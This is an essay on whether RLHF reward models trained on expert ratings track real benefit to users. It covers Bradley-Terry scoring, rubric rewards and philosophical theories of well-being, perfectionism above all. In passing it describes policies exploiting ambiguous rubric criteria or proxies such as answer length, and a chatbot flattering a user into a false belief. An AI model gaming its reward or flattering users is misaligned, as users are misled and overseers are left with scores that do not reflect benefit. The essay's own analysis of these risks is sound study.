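# Do reward models trained on expert ratings track real benefit to users?

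## How expert ratings become a reward, and the argument that this serves users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that builds a chatbot pays people to compare or score sample answers, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers earn high predicted scores. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing a eulogy or replying to a parent whose child has a fever, where a computer can't check the answer the way it can check whether a program runs.

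At first the ratings came mostly from crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for low pay. Developers now also buy them from doctors, lawyers, teachers and professional writers, at professional prices. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). This spending rests on the assumption that an AI trained to satisfy specialists will benefit its users. The assumption is plausible, but it has several parts, which are easier to see once the training process is explained.

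### From a prompt to a trained model

Most companies do not publish the details. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples of human preference data. One of them, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), covers every step from prompt to finished model. The prompts came from archives of real conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Three to five people then independently rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified their rating in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not consult an AI. Judges of science questions needed a degree in the subject, judges of code needed work experience as software engineers, and judges of other languages had to be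 fluent. More than 6,400 people took part, producing a little over 40,000 comparisons.

The team then cleaned the data by keeping the three closest judgements for each pair, averaging them and rounding the result. If those three still differed widely, the team discarded the pair. Suppose four annotators give −2, −2, −1 and +2. The team drops the +2, averages the others to −1.67, rounds that to −2, and records a clear win for the first answer. The fourth annotator may have been careless or may have noticed something the others missed, but either way the cleaning removes the disagreement before training starts.

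The team used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which learns to predict how raters would score or rank an answer. They took an existing language model, Llama 3.3, and added a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training raises that number for answers that won their comparisons and lowers it for answers that lost. Developers use a reward model's output to train another AI, called the *policy*, which writes the answers.

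Training the policy is a loop. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, each answer competes against the average of the others. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first beats the average of its rivals by 1.33 and becomes more likely, the second exactly equals its rivals' average and stays put, and the last two fall short by 0.67 and become less likely. Repeat this over thousands of prompts and the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers usually put a brake on the drift. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the standard objective as

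expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving.

No human reads the answers during this loop. The raters scored other models' answers earlier, and the reward model extrapolates from those ratings. This works well by the usual measures. On a benchmark graded by another AI, GPT-4 Turbo, the score of Nvidia's policy rose from 8.29 to 9.24. That is decent evidence that the training does what its developers intend, but not that it benefits users, because the benchmark grades only the answers and doesn't measure what happens to people who act on them.

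### From votes to a number

The step from comparisons to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives its modern form. Give answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score has no natural zero. A reward of 5 means that the judges would probably prefer the answer to one with a reward of 3, not that the answer is good.

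Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If four experts compare answers A and B and three prefer A, the log-likelihood of their votes is 3 log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d), where d is A's score minus B's. This is highest when sigmoid(d) = 3/4, so the fitted gap is ln 3, or about 1.10 in A's favour. If three of four lay raters, people without recognised training in the subject, prefer B, the gap is −1.10. Pooling the two groups gives each answer four of the eight votes and a gap of 0, even though each group had a clear preference. The developer's choice of raters therefore determines what the policy learns. A policy trained on the experts' ratings learns to write like A, one trained on the lay raters' learns to write like B, and one trained on the pooled ratings learns to favour neither.

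(A real reward model scores thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, so it will rarely hit 1.10 exactly. The sharing also keeps the numbers finite. If all four experts had preferred A, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone would be infinite.)

The gap depends on how the votes split, not on how much was at stake. If one of two replies about chest pain omits the advice to call an ambulance, and three in four doctors catch the omission and prefer the other reply, the gap is 1.10. It is also 1.10 if three in four doctors prefer the warmer of two sound replies about hay fever. Developers can partly correct for this. Nvidia's team used a scaled version of the formula that gives more weight to pairs where annotators strongly preferred one reply, but this still relies on raters' own reports of how strong their preference was.

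The formula uses only ratings and has no term for whether the patient called the ambulance, the student passed, or the contract held up in court. This limit comes more from the data than from the mathematics. Someone could define the "preferred" answer as the one whose reader did better six months later and fit the same equation. Hardly anyone does, because such outcomes arrive slowly and are expensive to collect. Lambert accordingly describes reward models as "proxy objectives" and, in another chapter of the same book, calls human judgement "an indirect metric for the target reward".

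### What experts hand over

Experts most often give input by choosing between two answers, but they can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Lambert observes that nearly all developers train on comparisons and keep such scores as supplementary data. In *LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM Team, raters graded each turn of a tutoring conversation on how closely it followed a teacher's instructions, which might include a rule against revealing the answer. Those labels trained a reward model, which then scored the policy. Because the labels measured adherence, a tutor could score well by following instructions that don't help students learn.

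An expert can also rewrite the answer. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers edited. Each edit yields a comparison in which the edited paragraph is preferred to the original, and each paragraph also has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Edits are useful because they supply a better version, while a choice between two bad paragraphs reveals little about what a good one would look like.

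The form that has grown fastest is the *rubric*, a written list of criteria, each worth points, used to score an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, calculates the reward as the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. One sample rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why only a partial correction is wise, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's data correctly and 2 for interpreting the lab result, and it deducts 1 for ignoring the danger of overcorrection. An answer that applied the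 formula, used the data correctly and then recommended the full 780 would still get at least 7 of the 22 available points, even with the penalty.

Rubrics make the expert's influence on the reward less direct. In that project, another AI marks answers against the rubric during training, and the two together serve as the reward model. An AI also wrote most of the rubrics, working from reference answers. When the team trained on physicians' rubrics instead, the policy scored 34.8% on a health benchmark, against 35.9% with the AI-written ones. The expert's role can therefore be limited to writing a reference answer, which an AI converts into criteria. Shan and Shao warn that criteria in ordinary language can be ambiguous and that the policy can exploit them.

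It is hard to tell how the largest developers combine these forms. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and that their feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria". OpenAI presents the rubrics as a way to measure answers and does not say whether they also supply the reward in training. Lambert complains that, in the industry generally, the path from the instructions raters receive, through the data, to the finished model's behaviour remains largely unaudited.

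### Why specialists replaced crowdworkers

RLHF depends on people being able to judge which of two answers is better, which they can often do even when they couldn't write the better one. But in many subjects, models now write answers that laypeople can't reliably judge. A layperson can tell a fluent paragraph from a garbled one but has little basis for choosing between two fluent paragraphs about drug interactions.

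Wang and colleagues say they recruited specialists because early public datasets relied on crowdworkers or volunteers with few quality controls and contained many poor labels, and because people now bring chatbots much harder problems. They add that the companies with the strongest AI systems still pay human specialists. Those payments are fair evidence that developers find the data valuable, but we can't infer much from them about what it is valuable for.

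凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a commercial explanation. Chatbots trained on the older kind of ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming dependable, except in programming, where a computer can test code automatically. AI companies set out to create similar tests for other occupations, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what good work consists of. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. The work came through Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes the same shift at Mercor's competitors Scale AI,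 Toloka and Turing.

These reasons all concern the rater's ability to recognise a good answer. They explain why a cardiologist should judge answers about the heart, but they don't show that a good answer helps its reader, and nobody who does this work is paid to check whether it does.

### Approval, benefit and tracking

*Approval* is a rater's or user's favourable judgement of an answer at the time of judging. *Benefit* is the difference the answer makes to how well the user's life goes, whatever anyone thinks of it. In easy cases the two coincide, as when someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, likes the answer, and uses it to fix the tap.

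User approval, expert approval and real benefit can differ. For example, a student with an essay due in the morning might ask a chatbot to write it. The chatbot could write the whole essay, or it could draw a rough thesis out of the student, have them write a first paragraph, and comment on it. The student approves of the finished essay, while a writing teacher who compares both answers approves of the tutoring. The teacher is probably right, but the benefit depends on things neither has seen yet, such as whether the student writes a better essay next month and what that ability is worth to them later. If the student gives up after the second question and hands in nothing, the tutoring helped nobody, even though the teacher approved of it. Expert approval is better informed than the student's, but it is still a judgement and can be wrong.

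In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025), 189 educators played the part of students, talked to two AI models in turn, and said which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own model, tied for first place with ChatGPT-4o. When 206 educators and teaching experts reviewed the same conversations, they clearly preferred Gemini. "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," one educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, but judged it "not good at all" as a tutor. Since both groups included educators, expertise alone can hardly explain the difference; it also mattered whether they were playing the student or reviewing the conversation. Both groups reported only their approval. The experiment did not measure what anyone learned, and the team acknowledges that this would take randomised trials, which are slow and expensive.

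The practical case for ratings is that measuring benefit directly is expensive. Ratings are a *surrogate measure*, something easy to observe that stands in for the outcome one cares about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. A surrogate can differ from the outcome but must *track* it. Ratings track benefit if they rise and fall with it, including on new answers and after training. The last condition is demanding, because ratings that matched benefit on all 40,000 of Nvidia's comparisons would still fail to track it if they stopped matching it on the answers a policy later learns to write, which are the only ones users see.

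### The argument in four premises

The case for training on expert ratings can now take an explicit form.

1. Learning: the reward model reproduces expert ratings, including on answers that no expert has seen.
2. Detection: the ratings detect excellence, meaning the real quality of an answer by the standards of its subject.
3. Link: excellent answers benefit the users who receive them.
4. Robustness: the first three premises remain true when developers train a policy to score as highly as possible.

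Therefore, a policy trained in this way benefits its users.

Each premise has a plausible everyday counterpart. Apprentices pick up their teachers' standards, good editors know good prose, sound medical advice generally helps, and people who work towards a sensible target generally improve. But if expert ratings correlate at 0.7 with excellence, and excellence correlates at 0.7 with benefit, the correlation between ratings and benefit can still be anything from −0.02 to 1. It is lowest when whatever experts reward besides excellence harms users, such as thoroughness that exhausts a frightened reader. Detection and link can therefore both be largely true while ratings are worthless as a guide to benefit. The argument works only if both premises hold nearly without exception or their errors are unrelated.

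The learning step can fail even if the experts judge perfectly well, because the reward model may learn something else, perhaps that they tended to choose the longer answer. The policy then trains on a reward that doesn't accurately reflect the experts' judgement. More data or a better reward model might fix this without any change in the experts.

Someone who denies that expert ratings detect what is good would object to the ratings themselves. On this view, the ratings express what members of a profession approve of, including its house style and habits of caution, and this can differ from what is good. Even a flawless reward model would therefore only reproduce that approval more faithfully.

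A critic can accept that the answers are as good as the experts think and still doubt that they help users. An essay written for a student may deserve top marks but leave the student no better at writing, and a flawless legal memorandum can be useless to a tenant who cannot follow it. Whether good answers benefit users also depends heavily on what benefit is. Philosophers disagree over whether a life goes well through pleasure, satisfied desires or developed abilities, and the claim that good answers benefit users may be true on one theory and false on another.

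Someone who denies robustness can accept that the first three premises held for ordinary answers before the policy was trained. The objection is that a policy searching for high scores will find unusual answers for which those premises fail. Inspecting the original ratings would not reveal this, because those answers did not yet exist.

Rejecting any of the four premises removes this reason to expect benefit, but it does not show that the trained AI harms users or fails to help them, since an answer can do good for reasons its raters never considered. Accepting all four would not settle whether the raters had any right to decide on users' behalf, because being right about what would be good for someone does not give a stranger the authority to choose it for them.

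## Theories of benefit and the perfectionist case for excellence

The claim that excellent answers benefit the people who receive them is unclear until we define benefit. Philosophers discuss this under the name of *well-being*, meaning whatever is ultimately good *for* a person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Contemplating it may be good for people, and then the benefit lies in their contemplation. Likewise, the quality of an excellent answer can be real, but any benefit has to occur in the life of the person who reads it.

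### Four accounts of a good life

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), divided theories of well-being into hedonistic theories, desire theories and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard. Perfectionism sometimes counts as an objective list theory and sometimes as a fourth kind. To compare them, suppose a man who dreads public speaking asks a chatbot to help with the speech he has to give at his daughter's wedding, and a professional speechwriter rates the answers.

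Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. A hedonist rater would ask which answer leaves the father happier overall, counting the week of dread, the evening and the memories, and would value good prose only for its effect on that happiness. John Stuart Mill added that some pleasures are higher in quality, and that "competent judges" who have experienced both kinds can tell which. Like expert raters, Mill's judges compare two options and choose, but they have lived through both, while the speechwriter has only read two drafts. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you whatever experiences you most wanted while you believed they were real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more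 than how life feels. A chatbot that persuaded the father that his clumsy speech was wonderful would do something similar on a small scale, by giving him a pleasant experience based on a false belief.

Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. A rater who applied this theory would need to know whether the father wants to say something of his own or just to get through three minutes without humiliation, because a polished ready-made speech would satisfy only the second desire. Economists favoured this theory because choices reveal desires and so make them measurable. But simply adding up satisfied desires can make an addiction count as a benefit. Parfit imagined a free, addictive drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong desire every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. A chatbot that users come to feel they can't do without would count as a benefit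 for the same reason. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would still have if fully informed. The full-information view is related to ideal-adviser theories, which hold that your good is what a better-informed version of you would want for you. John Rawls described a hard case for it, a brilliant and fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others think the example refutes the theory.

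On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *The Elements of Well-Being* defends a list that includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but excludes the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. A rater using this list would check whether the speech brings father and daughter closer and whether giving it is an achievement for him. Critics call such lists elitist and ask why these items belong on them and others don't. Defenders can answer that they, like hedonists, have only reflective judgement to rely on.

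Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing and exercising human capacities to a high degree. On this view, knowledge and achievement belong on the list because gaining them exercises capacities central to being human. A perfectionist rater would consider what the father does with the draft, such as whether he searches his memory, decides what he wants to say and masters his nerves. The best answer might be four questions about his daughter and the advice to rehearse aloud, with no speech for the speechwriter to rate.

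These theories all make the value of the speech's quality depend on facts about the father, most of which the speechwriter doesn't know. None of them treats that quality as a benefit in itself.

### What writers on AI have made of these theories

Research on AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, has mostly avoided choosing a theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. According to IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, developers of most widely deployed systems assume, openly or not, that behaviour that matches people's preferences will also match their values.

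Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests (what is objectively best for them), and moral values. Revealed preferences can differ from interests because people want things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction for example, and because people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. Better information corrects ignorance, but a fully informed person can still want to hurt themselves.

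Gabriel thinks that disagreement about interests is fairly narrow, because most people accept that health, security, education, relationships and autonomy are good for them. He is right about these goods, and this agreement helps when a doctor rates advice on chest pain. It helps much less when the goods compete, as when a tired student has to choose between sleep and learning to write. Gabriel also thinks that interests alone are not enough to guide AI, since stealing might be in my interest without my being entitled to steal. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

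Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and reject preferences as the target altogether. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, revise them, and sometimes have no settled preference between options that are good in very different ways. Their most important point for expert ratings is that raters who say which answer follows the instructions better, or which is more harmless, are making *goodness-of-a-kind* judgements. An answer may be good as an instance of instruction-following, or as a legal memo, but may not be good for the user overall. On this account, RLHF practitioners are wrong to say that it fits AI to users' preferences. It has always fitted AI to standards for particular kinds of work, and the ratings are evidence of what those standards are.

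This describes the speechwriter's job accurately, but it means the ratings themselves don't support the link between excellence and benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do think a single score can be adequate in narrow settings where people know how to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework, where the trade-off might be correctness against verbosity. Homework is a strange example, because almost all its value comes from the effect that doing it has on the pupil, and a score for correct and concise solutions leaves that out.

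Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose targeting the ideal of a good assistant, one that admits uncertainty about what a person values, leaves hard choices to that person, and puts their deeper values ahead of a passing request. Everyone affected would negotiate the content of this ideal, and raters would judge answers against it. This improves on asking which answer is better written. But whether a good assistant writes the pupil's homework depends partly on what is good for the pupil, so anyone spelling out the ideal still needs a theory of benefit.

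More recently, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed making flourishing itself the goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected how AI could help people live well. It sets out the same four families of theory and declines to choose among them because, it argues, their elements support one another: virtues help people reach meaningful goals, reaching them brings satisfaction, and satisfaction brings happiness. This is often true, but it is an empirical claim about how lives tend to go, and a rater comparing two answers needs a way to decide in the cases where it is false. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves observe that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to real understanding.

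Laukkonen and colleagues are more definite about measurement. They want long-term studies of whether an AI supports a person's growth or makes them dependent on it. They suggest tracking *scaffolded success*, in which the AI helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it, or at least supervise it, without help later. This is close to a perfectionist standard, although the group is officially neutral. They also worry about paternalism and want users to choose which goals a system pursues for them.

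Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, turn an objective list into a test. They put 1,229 questions to 28 models and used AI judges, acting as experts in each area, to score the answers on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The best models reached 72 out of 100. The team combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the total when scores are uneven. A model with 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would get 66, compared with an arithmetic mean of 79. This choice is philosophical, because it limits how far one good can make up for the lack of another. The choice of dimensions is philosophical too. Most of them come from a Harvard research programme whose director, Tyler VanderWeele, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and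 colleagues nevertheless made faith a separate dimension, and it was among the areas where models did worst. The benchmark scores models' answers and does not measure whether users flourish.

### Perfectionism from Aristotle to the present

Of the four theories, perfectionism looks the most promising for defending expert ratings, because it is the one built around excellence. Its oldest argument is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A flute player's characteristic activity is playing the flute, and the good of a flute player, as such, lies in playing well. Aristotle asks whether human beings, as such, have a characteristic activity too. He concludes that it is the exercise of reason, since plants also stay alive and other animals also perceive. The human good therefore lies in exercising reason well, which for Aristotle means in accordance with the virtues.

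Modern perfectionists have had to define human nature more carefully, because a trait unique to humans isn't necessarily worth developing. Only humans light fires, for example, but lighting more of them doesn't make anyone's life better. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), the most influential recent statement of the view, looks instead for properties that are essential to humans as living things, even if other creatures share them. Hurka identifies a healthy, active body and two forms of rationality: theoretical, which people exercise in forming well-grounded beliefs, and practical, which they exercise in forming and carrying out plans. His standard is maximising, so someone with extraordinary talent who stops at a respectable level falls short.

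Richard Kraut's *What Is Good and Why* (2007) offers a gentler theory, presented explicitly as an account of what is good *for* people. Kraut holds that people flourish by developing their powers of thought, feeling, perception and social life, along with their physical powers, and by enjoying their exercise. Because enjoyment is required, practising a skill in misery doesn't count as flourishing.

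Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) is about the good that chatbots most obviously threaten. On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it brings about through the person's competence rather than luck. Much of the value comes from the difficulty, because overcoming it exercises both will and reason. Making a task effortless therefore removes the achievement and leaves only the product.

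### From excellence to benefit

A perfectionist defence of expert ratings could run as follows.

1. A person's life goes better, for that person, the more highly they develop and exercise their human capacities.
2. Writing, diagnosing, proving and teaching all exercise those capacities, and each has standards that trained people understand.
3. An answer that meets the standards does more to develop or exercise its reader's capacities than an answer that falls short of them.
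4. Therefore, other things being equal, excellent answers benefit their readers more than poor ones.

The claim about standards is the easiest to grant here. Whether experts can in fact apply those standards reliably is a matter for evidence.

The claim that good answers develop their readers has some merit. A lucid proof lets a reader follow reasoning that they might only pretend to follow in a muddled one. Accurate information about eviction law helps a tenant make a plan that works, which is an exercise of practical reason in Hurka's sense. Learners of most crafts start by studying good examples. But there is a limit to what anyone can do for another person's development, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) traces to Kant. Many of the goods that perfectionists care about require self-direction. I can pay for your piano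 lessons and keep the house quiet, but I can't practise for you. An excellent answer similarly supplies materials and conditions, and the reader's capacities improve only if the reader uses them. The claim therefore holds for only some answers and users.

### Objections to the perfectionist account of benefit

The claim that developing one's capacities is good *for* a person is more controversial, and Hurka is among those who doubt it. According to PhilPapers, he regards perfectionism as a theory of the objectively good life and not of well-being. For example, a pianist who gives up her health and friendships to reach the highest level may have an excellent life but have sacrificed her own good to it. In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2020) even denies that "good for" expresses a useful, distinct evaluative idea, arguing that it is either merely descriptive or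 reduces to what is simply good. If he is right, the argument above can show that excellent answers make users' lives better, but not that they make them better for the users, so perfectionism doesn't support a developer's advertised claim of benefit.

The usual reply is that this argument assumes its conclusion. Imagine a world containing one person whose life is good for them and nothing else of value. Calling that world simply good seems to leave out that its value is value for somebody. Other perfectionists, including Kraut, disagree with Hurka. *Prudential Perfectionism* does too, and defends "Bare Bones Perfectionism", the view that what is good for a creature is the excellent exercise of its characteristic capacities. One attraction of this view is that it explains why what is good for a person differs from what is good for a cat.

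L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), accuses perfectionists of confusing two kinds of value, being a fine specimen of one's kind and faring well. At the end of your life you could be proud of how far you had developed your talents and still wish you had got more out of living. The function argument looks vulnerable to this charge because it derives what is good for a human being from what makes someone a good human being. Haybron, in *Well-Being and Virtue*, makes a similar case against Aristotle's followers. He offers counterexamples, finds their treatment of pleasure deeply implausible, and suspects that much of perfectionism's appeal depends on the ambiguity of the phrase "a good life".

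A perfectionist can concede that the two ideas are distinct and maintain that the same thing satisfies both. Hedonists are in the same position, since "pleasure" and "well-being" don't mean the same thing either. This reply defends the theory but not the function argument, so perfectionists need other support, which has to come from judgements about cases. Aristotle offers some in his long portraits of virtuous and vicious lives. The experience machine also supports perfectionism, if you share the reaction that people on it are missing out by not doing anything. But the pianist case counts against it. I find perfectionism plausible as an account of part of what is good for people and much less plausible as an account of all of it, so a rater who looked only for development would overlook some benefits.

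(A different worry is that perfectionists have trouble saying why developing human nature should be valuable at all. This is hard to answer, but it isn't peculiar to them. A hedonist who has to say why pleasure is good soon runs out of things to say as well.)

Peter Railton's objection bears more directly on chatbots. He holds that something can be part of a person's good only if it appeals to them, or would if they were informed and rational. Philosophers call this the *resonance constraint*. A perfectionist who tells a contented gardener that she would be better off if she understood number theory seems to violate it. One response is that a theory can be elitist and true. A more popular response is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge or achievement benefits people only when they also enjoy or want it. Kraut's theory has a similar effect because it requires enjoyment.

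For a strict perfectionist, a user's dislike of an answer matters only as a sign that the user may not engage with it. On a hybrid theory, some favourable attitude on the user's part is part of the benefit itself, so a rater's expertise cannot replace it. That attitude can come long after the user reads the answer. A child who hates practising scales at nine may be glad of it at twenty, and a hybrid theory can count that later gladness.

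Perfectionists disagree about which capacities count. Gilabert notes in *Perfectionism and Dignity* that Hurka looks to physical capacities and to theoretical and practical rationality, while T. H. Green, a Victorian philosopher, concentrated on the capacity for moral deliberation. Some critics doubt that any account of human nature will both give plausible results and explain anything. Perfectionists can instead list the excellences without appealing to human nature, but they still have to explain why these items belong on the list.

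The choice affects ratings. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to take over her household budget so that she has more time to paint. A good answer relieves her of some practical reasoning and lets her practise an art. Whether she gains depends on how much each capacity matters, and perfectionists have no agreed way to weigh them. They can reply that the theory never required one best life, since people with different talents do well to develop different sides of themselves, and some goods may be impossible to rank. That is reasonable, but it also means that an accountant who rates the answer can't tell from its quality how much it benefits her. Similarly, Hurka (2021) observes in *Perfectionism* that whether the theory favours liberty in politics depends on which states it counts as good, and that it does if autonomy is one of them. A perfectionist who counts autonomy as a good therefore has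 some reason to let the woman decide.

### Excellence of the answer and excellence of the user

Even if perfectionism withstands all these objections, expert raters usually judge the excellence of the answer, while perfectionists value the excellence of the user. The perfectionist defence of expert ratings therefore works only if excellent answers make users themselves more excellent, which they sometimes do.

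Suppose the student with an essay due in the morning needs 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War, and a historian would give the chatbot's version top marks. In Bradford's terms, this is a product without an achievement, so a perfectionist should reject the top-rated answer and prefer comments on the student's own draft. The historian might well agree if asked which answer teaches better. But a historian instructed to pick the better essay will make the wrong choice, and will do so more reliably the more accurately they judge essays.

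This verdict also depends on the student. One who takes the model essay apart to see how it works may learn more from it than from comments. A nurse who would have to miss choir practice to write the "reflective essay" required to renew her registration may develop more by singing. Perfectionists assess whole lives, and nobody can develop every capacity at once, so they object to delegation only when someone delegates an activity that was doing them good.

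Suppose a woman describes months of tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold, and a chatbot correctly suggests an underactive thyroid and tells her which blood test to ask for. She has exercised no medical skill, but it would be absurd to withhold the suggestion so that she could work it out herself. She needs the treatment, which will restore the energy her other activities depend on. Hurka also counts bodily health as part of perfection in its own right. Hedonists, desire theorists and defenders of any sensible list of goods would approve too, so a developer who trains on doctors' judgements of accuracy can ignore the philosophical dispute in cases like this one.

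Suppose that a medical student working through practice cases types in the same symptoms and gets the same reply. The reply is just as accurate, and a doctor would give it the same score, but it has done the student's exercise for them. A patient with diabetes falls in between. She needs the right insulin dose tonight, but she also needs to become good at managing the condition over decades, so an answer that gives only the number helps her less in the long run. The sample rubric on sodium bicarbonate described earlier has the same limitation, because all 22 of its points are for what the answer contains. The same reply would earn the same reward whether it went to a doctor at the bedside, who needs the dose, or to a student revising for an exam, who needs practice in calculating it.

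**The poem read for pleasure.** Someone on a train asks for a poem. She isn't trying to learn anything, and reading it won't make her healthier. A poet rating two candidates prefers a dense, original poem to a neat comic one. A perfectionist has reason to agree, since reading a good poem exercises attention, imagination and feeling, and a richer poem gives them more to work on, but only if the reader engages with it. In an example with invented numbers, the dense poem is worth 5 to a reader who engages with it, the comic one is worth 2, and neither is worth anything to a reader who doesn't. If this reader has a 20% chance of engaging with the dense poem and a 90% chance with the comic one, the expected benefits are 1.0 and 1.8. The poet's ranking is correct for a reader who engages with both poems, but following it makes this reader worse off on average. The dense poem would benefit her more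 on average only if her chance of engaging with it rose above 36%.

The other theories disagree about this case. A hedonist would give her whichever poem she will enjoy more. So would someone who accepts the list in *The Elements of Well-Being*, at least as far as beauty is concerned, because the list doesn't include appreciating beauty. Some perfectionists would also accept the funny poem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism describes versions that require only enough of goods such as aesthetic experience, not as much as possible. On those views, a reader who gets plenty of serious poetry elsewhere loses nothing by reading a funny poem on the train.

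The two kinds of excellence tend to coincide when the user needs to have something, such as a diagnosis or a working contract, and to diverge when the user needs to do something themselves. Reading a poem is a mixed case, because the reader is given the poem but has to do the reading themselves. Most people use chatbots for all of these, sometimes within one conversation.

Developers could try to close the gap by asking experts which answer leaves the user more capable. Teachers already have some practice in judging this. But experts would then have to predict what a stranger will learn or become, and only evidence such as tutoring trials can show whether their predictions are accurate. Greater capability is also the wrong goal for the woman with the thyroid problem, who wants to be well, not to become better at endocrinology. A perfectionist developer would therefore need to know something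 about the user before deciding which answer to reward. A reward model that receives only the conversation and the answer can use such information only when the user mentions it, and most people who ask for 1,500 words on the First World War don't say why they want them.

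## Whether expert judgement detects excellence or only expresses approval

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The same question applies to raters. When three teachers prefer one tutoring answer to another, they may be responding to better teaching, or "better teaching" may just be a name for what teachers prefer.

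On the *detecting view*, an answer is excellent or not before anyone rates it, and experts notice which. On the *constituting view*, expert approval makes an answer excellent, much as votes make someone the winner of an election. The views differ over whether experts can be wrong. If experts detect excellence, a whole profession can be mistaken, as doctors were during the centuries when they bled their patients. If their approval constitutes it, an individual can disagree with the profession, but the profession can't be wrong. The four annotators discussed earlier scored a pair of answers −2, −2, −1 and +2. On the constituting view, Nvidia's team loses nothing by dropping the +2, but on the detecting view, that annotator may be the only one who spotted the error.

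On a more moderate version of the view that expert approval constitutes excellence, excellence is what experts would approve of if they had enough time and information and no bias. Real raters can then be wrong, even all at once, because they may be rushed or ill-informed.

Expert judgement may detect quality in some answers and create it in others. A patient's blood chemistry doesn't depend on what doctors think of it, so a doctor who rates a dose is trying to detect whether it is right. The proper layout of a legal memo is largely a convention among lawyers, so it is plausible that their approval is what makes a layout good. Most answers mix the two kinds of quality, and the rater gives one score for both.

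The constituting view makes the detection premise true by definition, so the defence of expert ratings then depends entirely on the link premise. If excellence is whatever experts approve of, "excellent answers benefit users" means "whatever experts approve of benefits users", which is the conclusion the argument was supposed to support. No theory of well-being described above makes a stranger's approval part of a user's benefit.

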